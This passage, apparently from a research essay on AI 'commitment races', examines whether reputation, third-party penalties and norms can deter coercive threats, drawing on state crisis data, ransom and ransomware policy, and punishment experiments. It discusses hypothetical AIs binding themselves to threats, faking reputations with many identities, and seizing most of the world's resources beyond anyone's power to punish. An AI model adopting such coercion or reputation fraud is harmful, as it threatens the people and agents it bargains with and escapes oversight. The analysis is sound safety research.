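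An AI that could bind itself to make no further demands would remove one of its target's main reasons to resist, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that reputation will restrain AIs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that coercion requires credible assurances as well as credible threats, and that a reputation for restraint helps a coercer give such assurances. The target would still have to worry about demands from everyone else who saw it yield.

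### Do states have reputations for resolve?

Reputation can't deter anyone unless observers draw conclusions from an agent's past behaviour. Political scientists disagree about whether governments do this when they judge each other's resolve, meaning willingness to risk war. Schelling thought that they did, and that if the United States failed to respond to a Soviet probe in one part of the world, it would invite bolder ones elsewhere. Several later scholars found little sign of this:

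- Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders didn't use American behaviour in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.
- Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders explain an opponent's retreat by the circumstances of the crisis, so a state that backs down doesn't get a reputation for weakness.
- Daryl Press studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War, and found no evidence that either predicted an opponent's behaviour from whether it had backed down before.

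Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that these scholars looked for reputation's effects too late. During a crisis, leaders concentrate on new information. Their opponent's record has already shaped their view of its interests, and may have influenced their decision to start the crisis. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain wouldn't use force to keep a colony. A study of only the crisis after the invasion would have missed that inference.

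Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their view on 2,332 military disputes and incidents between 1816 and 2001. A state that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded in ten years. They adjusted for how many disputes each state had been involved in. When they left out the challenger the state had yielded to, the increase was about 60%, so onlookers seem to learn from a dispute too, though less than the participants do. A change of leader made no clear difference.

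They also found that a state that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, but backing down over something else had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on such challenges.

The data can't fully separate the effect of reputation from that of weakness. A state might yield because it is growing weaker in ways the data don't capture, and attract challenges for the same reason. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, and the effect remained. This rules out permanent differences between states as the explanation, but not gradual decline.

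Even a doubled risk of later demands may not justify a fight. Suppose a target loses 2 each time it yields to a demand, and yielding now raises the chance that each later counterpart will make one from 5% to 10%. If the target would lose 6 by fighting, it should resist only if it expects more than 40 later counterparts. If it would lose 1,000, the threshold rises to almost 10,000 counterparts.

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, also points out that fighting one challenger can use up resources a state needs to deter the next. Even a highly resolved state may therefore do better to give in, and observers who understand this won't take the concession as a sign of weakness.

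The American war with Iran in 2026 has made this trade-off topical. Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* (2026) reports two surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which 100 former American officials and 251 scholars ranked five ways of deterring China, with 5 as the most effective. Among former officials, alliances and conventional military capabilities averaged about 3.5. Standing firm in other disputes averaged 2.9, or 2.4 if it weakened American forces. The scholars' rankings were similar. These rankings are opinions about what deters China, and none of the respondents represented China.

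Two recent studies did test public opinion in China. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, ran an experiment there in March 2022. Describing the American response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as weak made people see the United States as less resolved, but didn't change their attitudes towards Taiwan. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports experiments from 2022 and 2023, which found that the invasion slightly increased support for using force, including against Taiwan, and that information about Western military aid to Ukraine reduced this effect. China's leaders may think differently from the public.

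*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) reviews recent books and describes them as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters. I think the evidence supports a moderate effect that is strongest when the next dispute resembles the last. Reputation is therefore useful against repeated demands of a familiar kind, but a poor guide to how an agent will act in a bargain unlike any it has faced before.

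### When reputation stops working

Commitment races are most worrying when a single bargain decides a great deal, such as which AI will control most of the world's resources. The losing side may have no later bargains in which a reputation would help. A record from smaller bargains may not help much either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI agents people can rely on from day to day may still face extreme pressure to break agreements when the stakes are high.

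An agent making a threat in such a bargain has no reputation to build either, so it gains nothing by carrying the threat out. That helps the target only if the agent hasn't already bound itself to do so. Without reputation, binding commitments become the main way to make a threat credible, so agents again have a motive to commit first.

Very large harm has a similar effect, since an agent that will face only 50 later demands can't deter the 499 it would need to deter to make up for the harm. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo doubts that reputation will restrain AIs as well as it restrains people, partly because AIs may be able to make more devastating threats. His other reasons include that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against, and that an AI may not believe it lives among other powerful agents who would bully it if it showed weakness.

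That belief would be reasonable if an AI had only one serious rival, or if nobody else could see how the two dealt with each other. If A and B bargain in secret, A can yield without encouraging anyone except B. Secrecy also makes threats less useful, because B can't show later targets that it carried one out.

### Disposable identities and shared records

An agent that has cheated or bullied someone can escape its bad reputation if it can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on the economics of markets in which AI agents trade, argues that reputation alone may fail to discipline agents that can easily reset their identities.

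A target that can change its name after yielding loses only the 2 that the demand takes, because nobody will connect its new identity with the old one, so it has much less reason to resist. A bully that changes its name avoids retaliation but also gives up any reputation for carrying out threats. Being able to change names easily therefore helps bullies most when they can make their threats credible in some other way, for instance by showing their code.

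An agent can also fake a good record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for each other to look like a popular and trustworthy partner. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation of this kind on three blockchains that use ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback about them. A single feedback record was enough to fabricate a reputation, and it cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. An agent might similarly fake toughness by staging fights between its own identities.

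The usual remedy is to tie each agent to a person or organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends making it visible when several agents belong to the same principal, so that others can disregard those agents' endorsements of each other. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that binding agents to identities would make it easier to hold someone accountable for the agents' actions, though it could compromise confidentiality. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends accepting feedback only if it refers to a transaction that others can verify. These measures suit markets where a registry can set rules for everyone, but they would do little about an AI that never needed to register.

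AI systems also differ from people and states in that developers can run many copies of them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that copying an agent's capabilities costs almost nothing, and that no current standard lets anyone count AI agents as distinct entities. If counterparts know they are dealing with copies of one model, they can treat one copy's behavior as evidence about the rest.

A shared record could make reputation much more powerful. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each expect to face one demand. No copy can benefit later from its own refusal, but if the first copy refuses, it may deter demands on the other 999. If fighting means a loss of 6, the refusal has to deter only three of those demands to be worthwhile for the group. If the loss is 1,000, it has to deter at least 500, just over half.

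However, the copies may not act for the group's benefit. If each works for a different customer, the first customer bears the loss from the fight and the others benefit, as in the population model with refusers. A shared record also shows when copies give in, as well as when they resist. Someone who finds a threat that works on one copy can use it on all of them, and a model whose copies carry out their threats can intimidate people who have never dealt with any of them.

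The record may also go out of date. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that established reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address agents whose code changes or who behave differently from one subject to another. If a developer replaces a model with a new version under the same name, counterparts have to guess whether the new version will refuse what the old one refused. Someone may then think it worth threatening the new version to find out.

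## Norms and third-party penalties against coercive commitments

A target may resist coercion out of self-interest, to protect its reputation, but outsiders with no stake in the bargain can also make coercion unprofitable. They can punish the coercer, refuse to recognise the concessions it extracted, or forbid the target to comply. An agent that expects any of these responses has less to gain by committing early to a large demand.

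### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier division of 10 units, an agent that demands 8 from a target who will yield gets 3 more than it would from an even split. The demand isn't worthwhile if the expected penalty, which is its size times its probability, is more than 3. To deter the demand, the penalty therefore has to be above 6 if outsiders punish half of all such demands, and above 30 if they punish one in ten.

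Undoing coerced deals isn't enough to deter coercion. Suppose outsiders discover nine in ten coerced deals and replace each with an even split. The coercer still averages 5.3, slightly more than the 5 it would get by asking for half. If outsiders instead take away everything the coercer got, coercion yields less than asking for half once they do so more than three times in eight, the same threshold as under the refusal rule.

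A ban on paying penalizes the target instead of the coercer. A target that loses 2 by meeting a demand and 6 by fighting will normally yield, but it will resist if paying also brings a fine of more than 4. If it would lose 1,000 by fighting, the fine has to be more than 998, so a ban is hardest to enforce on the targets with the most to lose from fighting. Coercers who know that a target will obey the ban have no reason to make the demand. In effect, lawmakers commit the target to refusing, much as a company commits itself by having customers deal with an employee who has no authority to negotiate.

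### Who will pay to punish

Punishing a coercer usually harms the punisher too. If an outsider gives up 1 unit to take 3 from a coercer, everyone the coercer might have threatened next is safer, but only the outsider made a sacrifice to protect them. Each outsider would therefore prefer that someone else do the punishing. Punishing outsiders who stand by raises the same problem, because someone has to make a sacrifice to punish them as well.

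Many people punish even when they have nothing to gain from it. In 2004 the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published experiments in which students in Zurich could spend points to punish strangers who had done nothing to them. In the first experiment, player A had 100 points and could transfer up to 50 of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points and could spend them on punishing A, who lost 3 points for each one C spent. The 66 students played only once and anonymously, so C could not benefit from punishing. C chose a punishment for each possible transfer before learning how much A had given.

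Roughly 60% of the players in C's position punished A for any gift below 50. When A gave nothing, C spent an average of 14 points to punish A, which took 42 points from A. That still left A with 58, more than the 50 A would have kept by sharing equally.

Fehr and Fischbacher then compared outsiders with victims, in this game and in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows what an offender lost on average after gaining 10 points at someone else's expense:

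| How the offender gained 10 points | Loss when the victim could punish | Loss when one outsider could punish |
|---|---|---|
| Gave 10 less than half | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| Failed to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 25.2 | 9.3 |

(In the bottom row, the outsider's figure is for offenders whose partner had cooperated.)

Victims punished enough to make selfishness unprofitable, but a single outsider didn't. Carpenter and Matthews point out in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be only because the experiment had one outsider. Two outsiders who each punished as much as the average one would together take 12.4 points for every 10 withheld. But when several people can punish, each may leave it to the others.

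The sums were also small, since 14 points were worth about 4 Swiss francs. Questionnaire answers were consistent with anger motivating the punishers. A narrow consequentialist in C's position would have spent no points. AIs would therefore enforce a norm in this way only if they had acquired something like indignation from their developers or their training, or if each expected to benefit from punishing.

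### Refusing to recognise what the coercer took

Outsiders often find it easier to refuse to help a coercer than to punish one. Courts, for example, won't enforce a contract that someone signed because of a threat of violence. In *Barton v Armstrong*, an Australian case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1973, a businessman had agreed to buy out a man who had threatened to have him killed. Although he also had commercial reasons for the deal, the judges released him from it because the other man couldn't prove that the threats had made no difference to the businessman's decision.

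The law of duress mostly concerns how someone obtained a promise, not how the deal divides the gains. Judges can therefore apply it without a theory of fair shares, but they must decide which kinds of pressure are illegitimate. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an agreement in which a travel agent gave up its claims for unpaid commission after the airline it depended on threatened to stop supplying it with tickets. The airline was legally entitled to stop, and the judges were reluctant to treat hard bargaining as duress.

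International law has a similar rule for treaties. For centuries, a defeated state was bound by whatever peace terms it signed. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, voids a treaty if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The whole treaty is void, so the stronger state can't keep the parts it likes.

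At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt. States reached agreement by leaving the article as it was and condemning economic and political pressure in a separate declaration.

Even the narrow rule is hard to apply. In 1972 Iceland suggested that it had made a fishing agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The following year the International Court of Justice accepted that a treaty made under the threat of force would be void, but it found no evidence of such pressure and treated the agreement as freely negotiated.

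Governments can also refuse to recognise conquests. The United States announced in 1932 that it would not recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria, and the League of Nations took a similar position, but Japan kept the territory until 1945. The United States refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. This helped preserve the countries' legal claim to independence, but it didn't remove the Soviet army. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council declared the annexation void the next day, and in early 1991 a military coalition drove the Iraqi forces out.

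Non-recognition by itself reduces the value of a conquest, perhaps by making it harder to sell the territory's oil or borrow against it. If a share of 8 is worth only 7 without recognition, the coercer still gets more by taking it than by accepting an even split. Non-recognition works better against coerced promises than against seized possessions, because a coercer who needs a court to enforce a promise gets nothing if the court refuses.

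### Whether concessions invite more kidnapping

Ransom is one of the few kinds of coercion where researchers can compare targets that pay with targets that refuse. The United States adopted its policy of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers in 1973, the year members of the Palestinian group Black September took hostages in Khartoum and killed the American ambassador and his deputy.

Jenkins (2018) found little sign that the policy had reduced kidnappings in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review of the evidence for the RAND Corporation. Kidnappers may not know about the policy or may not believe it, particularly after the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. They may also want something the policy doesn't deny them, such as publicity, a human shield or money from the hostage's employer. One database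 lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of them, and most of these perpetrators were probably gangs seeking ransom from anyone who would pay.

There is better evidence that meeting kidnappers' demands encourages more demands. Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, and the government released 15 prisoners in exchange. The following year it released 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Jenkins adds, however, that the government made mass arrests after each release, and that the guerrillas lost the war despite winning every negotiation.

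Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested the effect statistically. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with a group of ten countries that reportedly pay. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won a concession:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
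| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues used a model that detects sudden shifts in the rate of kidnapping. They estimated that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over 1978–2013 as a whole.

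Two other studies that Jenkins describes found no such pattern. A 2015 report from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center concluded that jihadist groups mostly seize whoever is within reach, and that kidnappings of French citizens hadn't noticeably increased despite France's reputation for paying. New America, a think tank, examined 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. It did find that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from European Union countries, but only one in three from Britain and one in four from the United States.

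These results may be compatible. If kidnappers can't choose their victims by nationality, a ransom from one government encourages the kidnapping of people from every country. A government that refuses to pay then loses more of its own hostages but shares the benefit of deterring kidnappers with every other country, like the refusers in the population model.

A rough calculation shows how strong the temptation to concede can be. Suppose kidnappers would take 100 citizens of a country that refuses. At the American rate, 75 of them would not be freed. If conceding increased kidnappings by 87%, Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate, kidnappers would take 187 people, but at the European rate only about 37 would not be freed. A government that cared only about its own hostages might therefore concede even if that estimate is right. The calculation ignores what kidnappers do with the money, and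 it exaggerates the effect of policy because jihadists have other reasons to kill Americans.

Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. But this may depend on who the kidnappers are, since a penalty deters only people who mind it. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally didn't curb kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalists.

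### Bans on paying

Some governments have also tried to stop families from paying ransoms. A 1991 Italian law required the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnapping victims and their close relatives so that families couldn't raise a ransom. Kidnappings in Italy had already fallen well below their late-1970s peak, so it is hard to tell what effect the law had. According to Jenkins, outlawing ransoms in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect. He warns that such laws can lead families to negotiate in secret and make criminals of people trying to save a relative.

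A refusal that covers only some targets can also redirect kidnappers to the others. When Argentina's government refused to make concessions in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

Governments are now trying similar measures against ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Many gangs also steal the data and threaten to publish it, and some now do only that. In 2023, dozens of governments in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative pledged that institutions under their national authority shouldn't pay. North Carolina and Florida had already banned payments by state agencies and local governments.

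The British government went further on 3 December 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced a plan to ban schools, councils and hospitals from paying ransoms. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) explains that the ban would also cover operators of critical infrastructure. Ministers intend to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill. Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours. Ministers dropped an earlier proposal to make victims obtain a licence before paying, so companies outside the ban will not have to disclose a payment until after they make it. If gangs behave like the Argentine guerrillas, they will concentrate on those companies.

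Most ransomware victims already refuse to pay, though the figures depend on whom researchers count. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the incidents the company helped victims respond to between July and September ended without a payment. According to Veeam, which owns Coveware, the payment rate fell from 77% to 20% in six years. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a similar fall, from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, using data from the blockchain analysts Chainalysis. But Sophos (2026), a security company, found that 48% of victims whose data attackers had encrypted paid, about the same as in earlier years. Among state and local governments the rate was 72%, the highest of any sector, so a ban on payments by public bodies could change more decisions than the overall rates suggest.

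The decline in payments is weak evidence about the effect of bans, because most of it happened without them. Victims have become better at restoring their data from backups, and they have learned that gangs don't keep their promises. When police seized the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, investigators found that it had not deliberately deleted any victim's data since 2022, even for victims who had paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which someone reportedly paid to have stolen customer records deleted, and a second gang then appeared with samples of them. That quarter, 15% of victims who faced only a threat to publish stolen data paid.

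Widespread refusal to pay hasn't stopped ransomware attacks. In *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that gangs named 2,830 victims on their websites between July and September 2026, more than in any previous quarter. The number of active gangs rose from 91 to 117. Refusal may explain some of the increase in named victims, since gangs use these sites to pressure victims who haven't paid.

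The attacks continue partly because they can be profitable even when few victims pay. About one in five of Coveware's clients pays, and the average payment is just over $1 million, so a gang can expect about $200,000 per victim of this kind. If an attack takes $20,000 worth of effort, it is worthwhile as long as at least about one victim in fifty pays. Coveware's clients may be richer than most victims, but the example shows how little a falling payment rate achieves when threats are cheap to make. According to Computing, claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, the median payment more than quadrupled, and the gangs' total revenue barely changed.

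### Why kidnapping is rare

Dai doubts that AIs which learn from people would resist threats well, because people often give in to them. Kokotajlo replies that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but governments suppress kidnapping, so kidnappers don't seize a tenth of the population every year.

Jenkins's evidence supports Kokotajlo here. American families routinely pay ransoms for relatives kidnapped within the United States, often with the FBI's help. Such kidnappings are still rare because the kidnappers are likely to end up in prison. In Colombia, where the risk of prison was much lower, kidnappers took more than 2,000 people in some years. A population in which most people yield to threats can therefore still face few of them, if a third party makes threats unprofitable.

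Third-party penalties require an enforcer much stronger than any kidnapper. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo observes that brutal threats and costly fights still occur among people, especially under anarchy. Criminals are a small example of anarchy, since they can't ask the police to protect them from each other. In September 2026, according to Pogorelec, the ShinyHunters gang reportedly broke into the website of a rival gang, Cl0p, demanded money and a public apology, and warned that its demands would increase every 24 hours.

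Kokotajlo also remarked that governments practise a much more benign version of the coercion they suppress, because they jail people who don't pay taxes or follow the law. A group of AIs strong enough to stop others from making committed demands could make its own demands, and how benign these were would depend on the group.

### Agreeing on what to punish

Outsiders can't enforce a norm against bullying unless they agree on what bullying is. Fehr and Fischbacher's students had an easy case, because player A had received the 100 points by chance and an equal split was the obvious standard. Even so, in one of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, about 15% of outsiders punished players who had cooperated.

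People disagree much more when the standard is less obvious. Kokotajlo describes a board game in which a friend committed to making him lose if he made a certain move. Among the people he plays with, such commitments are normal and fun, but he suspects most people around the world would call them unsportsmanlike or even bullying.

Disagreement among outsiders could make a clash worse. In Kokotajlo's story of two AIs with different definitions of bullying, A claims 6⅔ of 10 units and B claims 5. If some outsiders accept Nash's bargaining solution and others accept Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the first group will punish A for taking too much and the second will punish B. The clash still happens, and each side now has allies.

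An agent also has a reason to promote whichever norm favours it. If A can persuade outsiders that anyone who denies it 6⅔ units is a bully, they will enforce A's demand and bear the losses from doing so. A may sincerely believe this, which makes the demand harder to recognise as self-serving. Agents might then race to get their preferred norms adopted, for the same reason they would otherwise race to commit.

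A norm against certain methods, like the law of duress, avoids some of these disputes. Outsiders could prohibit agents from binding themselves to a demand before the parties have talked, whatever the share. But this would also prohibit an agent from binding itself to reject most offers far below half, leaving it exposed to anyone who broke the rule undetected. Outsiders could instead allow agents to refuse a deal but not to threaten harm. That distinction is clear when someone threatens to blow up an island, but not in Chicken, where refusing to yield causes the crash.

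### Reaching the offender in time

The penalty also has to grow with the prize. If a committed demand would win an AI most of the world's resources, a 50% chance of punishment deters it only if the punishment is at least twice as bad as the prize is good. Once the AI has those resources, it may be too strong for anyone to punish. Outsiders would have to act together before it succeeded, but each could still hope that the others would do the fighting.

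Sometimes third parties can't reach the offender. After police disrupted the ransomware gang LockBit, some of its partners moved to rival gangs, and 42 ransomware brands claimed their first known victims between July and September 2026. Police can arrest some of the people behind these brands, but in acausal bargaining, outsiders may have no way to punish a coercer or even to learn that it has made a demand.

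An AI may also commit before it knows about the norm. If it has already bound itself to demand 80% when it learns that outsiders punish such demands, it can't back down. The outsiders must then either punish it, which won't change its behaviour, or let the demand stand, which would encourage uncommitted AIs to do the same.

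## How often coercive threats succeed

If targets usually refuse coercive demands, an agent gains little by committing to one early. Political scientists have counted how often targets give in when one state threatens another. States are a useful comparison for AIs because no police force protects them from each other.

### Threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one or more states made a compellent threat to use military force against another.

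Sechser counted only explicit demands for a material change, such as withdrawing troops. He left out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorists. He kept threats that look like bluffs in hindsight, because the target often couldn't have known at the time. He also kept threats that the challenger may have hoped the target would reject, so some of the threats counted as failures may have had the result the challenger wanted.

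Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. The rate varied a great deal with the kind of threat:

| Threats | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| With a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All others | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger spends more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
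| Challenger spends less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger is a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Challenger is not a democracy | 145 | 42.1% |

A show of force means mobilizing troops or holding conspicuous manoeuvres after making the demand. If the target gives in at once, there is no time for a show of force, so the success is counted among threats made without one. This should raise the success rate of those threats, but it is still only one in eight, so few governments seem to give in to verbal threats alone.

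Visible commitment is only one possible explanation for this. Post and Sechser explain in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* that some theorists think mobilizing ties a government's hands, because backing down afterwards would damage its reputation and its standing at home. Others think mobilizing helps because it shifts the military balance in the challenger's favour. This second explanation doesn't depend on commitment, since an army at the border is better placed to invade whether or not its government has bound itself to anything.

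In Sechser's data, threats from democracies succeeded slightly less often than other threats. According to an influential theory, they should be more credible, because voters punish leaders who make public threats and then back down. The data therefore give little support to the idea that leaders win concessions by making it harder for themselves to retreat.

Stronger challengers also succeeded less often, possibly because their targets feared further demands (see the earlier discussion of reputation). But Sechser's comparisons don't adjust for other factors, such as the size of the demand.

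Deterrent threats, which tell the target to leave things as they are, seem to work somewhat more often. Sechser cites two studies that found success rates of 59% and 50% for threats meant to protect another state from attack. He treats the comparison as tentative, because states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. If the difference is real, it slightly favours agents that commit to keeping what they have over those that commit to taking more, but it doesn't help when two AIs are dividing something that neither yet owns.

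### What counts as success

*Standoffs*, a chapter by Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, uses the same dataset but finds that only a little over 30% of threats succeeded. The figure is lower because the chapter counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger using military force. In 1968, for example, the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms, and Czechoslovakia complied only after minor combat. This is a success in Sechser's original count but a failure in the stricter one. The chapter also counts each challenger separately when several make a threat together, which gives 242 cases instead of 210.

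The stricter definition is better suited to judging whether threats work, since a threat is supposed to make fighting unnecessary. The looser one may better reflect what tempts a challenger, which might be happy to get its way after a brief fight. Neither counts partial compliance as success, although a challenger that demands a whole province and gets half of it may have done well.

Older datasets are much less suitable. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) found few threats of any kind in the datasets that researchers had most often used to test whether democracies make better threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that roughly 85% of the crises in one of these datasets involved no coercive threat, and that barely 10% of the disputes in another involved one. Many of those disputes were border clashes or quarrels over trespassing fishing boats.

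These datasets also count victories in war as successful threats. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as a victory for the United States, but the war happened because Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum to leave Kuwait. An earlier dataset of compellent threats had the opposite problem, because it counted every war as a failed threat. It included the 1973 surprise attack on Israel, even though Egypt and Syria had made no demand beforehand.

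Researchers disagree about whether individual threats succeeded, and a few disagreements can change a result. In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain found that 55% of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, but there were only 19 threats in all. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes. If those three are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27%.

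One of the three is an ultimatum that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly sent to China in 1953 to end the Korean War. Dulles made the threat to the Indian prime minister, apparently hoping he would pass it on, but the prime minister denied doing so. Sechser finds no evidence that it ever reached Chinese officials. If he is right, the threat can't have had any effect, just as throwing out your steering wheel in a game of chicken can't influence a driver who doesn't see you do it.

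### Nuclear threats

In Sechser and Fuhrmann's count, compellent threats succeeded 20% of the time when the challenger had nuclear weapons and 32% of the time when it didn't. The difference isn't statistically significant once they adjust for the issue at stake, conventional military power and other factors. Nuclear weapons therefore don't seem to help compellent threats succeed, but the data don't establish that they hurt.

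Most of these threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, even when the challenger possessed them. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, looked for cases in which a state actually threatened nuclear attack, openly or by implication, to make another state change something. They found only ten since 1945:

| Year | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States tells Japan to surrender | Japan surrenders |
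| 1956 | Soviet Union tells Britain and France to leave the Suez Canal | They withdraw, but probably because of American economic pressure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union tells Western powers to leave West Berlin | They refuse |
| 1961 | Soviet Union repeats the demand | They refuse |
| 1962 | United States tells Soviet Union to remove missiles from Cuba | Soviet Union removes them, in return for concessions |
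| 1969 | Soviet Union tells China to resume border talks | China refuses |
| 1969 | Soviet Union makes a second threat | China agrees to talk |
| 1969 | United States wants help ending the Vietnam War | Soviet leaders don't understand the signal |
| 1973 | United States wants Egypt to stop asking for American and Soviet troops | Egypt does so, but probably for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India tells Pakistan to stop supporting terrorists | Pakistan makes superficial concessions |

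Downes and Glaser count three successes (Japan, Cuba and the second threat to China), a success rate of 30%, but the sample is tiny and the successes are debatable. The Soviet Union invaded Manchuria in the same week that the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and historians still argue about how much each contributed to Japan's surrender. China agreed to border talks but conceded nothing in them. If the Chinese case is counted as a failure, the success rate falls to 20%.

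Downes and Glaser divide the ten threats according to whether the target saw the danger coming. When a crisis builds gradually, less determined targets can give in early, so those that remain when the nuclear threat arrives are hard to intimidate. A target taken by surprise hasn't had this chance to give in. By their classification, two of the four surprise threats succeeded, compared with one of the six that followed a gradual escalation. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but the reasoning matters for commitment races because an agent that discovers a commitment it hadn't anticipated is like a target taken by surprise.

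The Cuban case, which Downes and Glaser think has elements of both, began as something like a commitment race. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hoped to finish installing the missiles before the United States found out, which would have left President Kennedy to choose between accepting them and starting a war. American intelligence discovered them before he could finish. By the morning of 25 October, Khrushchev had concluded that he couldn't keep the missiles in Cuba without a war. He feared an American invasion that would escalate. Kennedy had just raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, but the news reached Moscow too late to influence Khrushchev's decision.

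Kennedy also made concessions, promising publicly not to invade Cuba and agreeing privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders could still change their plans once they saw how dangerous the crisis had become, which two agents with binding commitments could not have done.

The other failures are similar. Khrushchev kept extending his deadlines over Berlin and eventually cancelled them. India moved 800,000 troops to the Pakistani border and left them there for months. No threatening state used a nuclear weapon in any of the seven cases that Downes and Glaser count as failures. If these states had bound themselves to carry out their threats, each refusal could have led to a nuclear attack.

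### Seizing territory first

Sechser's data leave out the kind of coercion that most resembles moving first in a commitment race. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a tiny island that both claimed, and each warned the other to drop its claim. Sechser excludes the episode because each side had already taken the island when it made its demand, so the other could comply by doing nothing. Political scientists call such a seizure a fait accompli. The state that seizes the territory acts before its opponent can respond, and the opponent must then decide whether to fight.

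Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Altman finds that seizing a small area while trying to avoid a war has since become the main method, and that miscalculated seizures have sparked many of the wars since 1945.

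Seizures of territory are some of the best historical evidence for the commitment race worry. Governments do try to get ahead of each other this way, and they sometimes misjudge how the other side will respond. The seizures are also evidence that governments limit themselves, since they now mostly take areas small enough that the other side may not think them worth a war. But a seizure isn't purely a commitment, because it also gives the challenger physical possession, and the challenger can still withdraw if the reaction is worse than it expected.

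### When a threat is worth making

Whether a given success rate makes threats worthwhile depends on what the challenger stands to gain and lose. Suppose the challenger gains *g* if a threat succeeds and loses *c* if it fails, and the threat succeeds with probability *p*. On average, the challenger gains *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when *p* is above the break-even rate of *c*/(*g* + *c*). The thresholds of 91% and 50% in the earlier blackmail example follow from this formula.

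At Sechser's overall success rate of 41.4%, a threat is worthwhile only if the loss from failure is less than about 0.7 times the gain from success. At a 30% success rate, that limit falls to about 0.43 times the gain. The limit equals the gain for a challenger that makes a show of force, but is only a seventh of the gain for one that relies on words.

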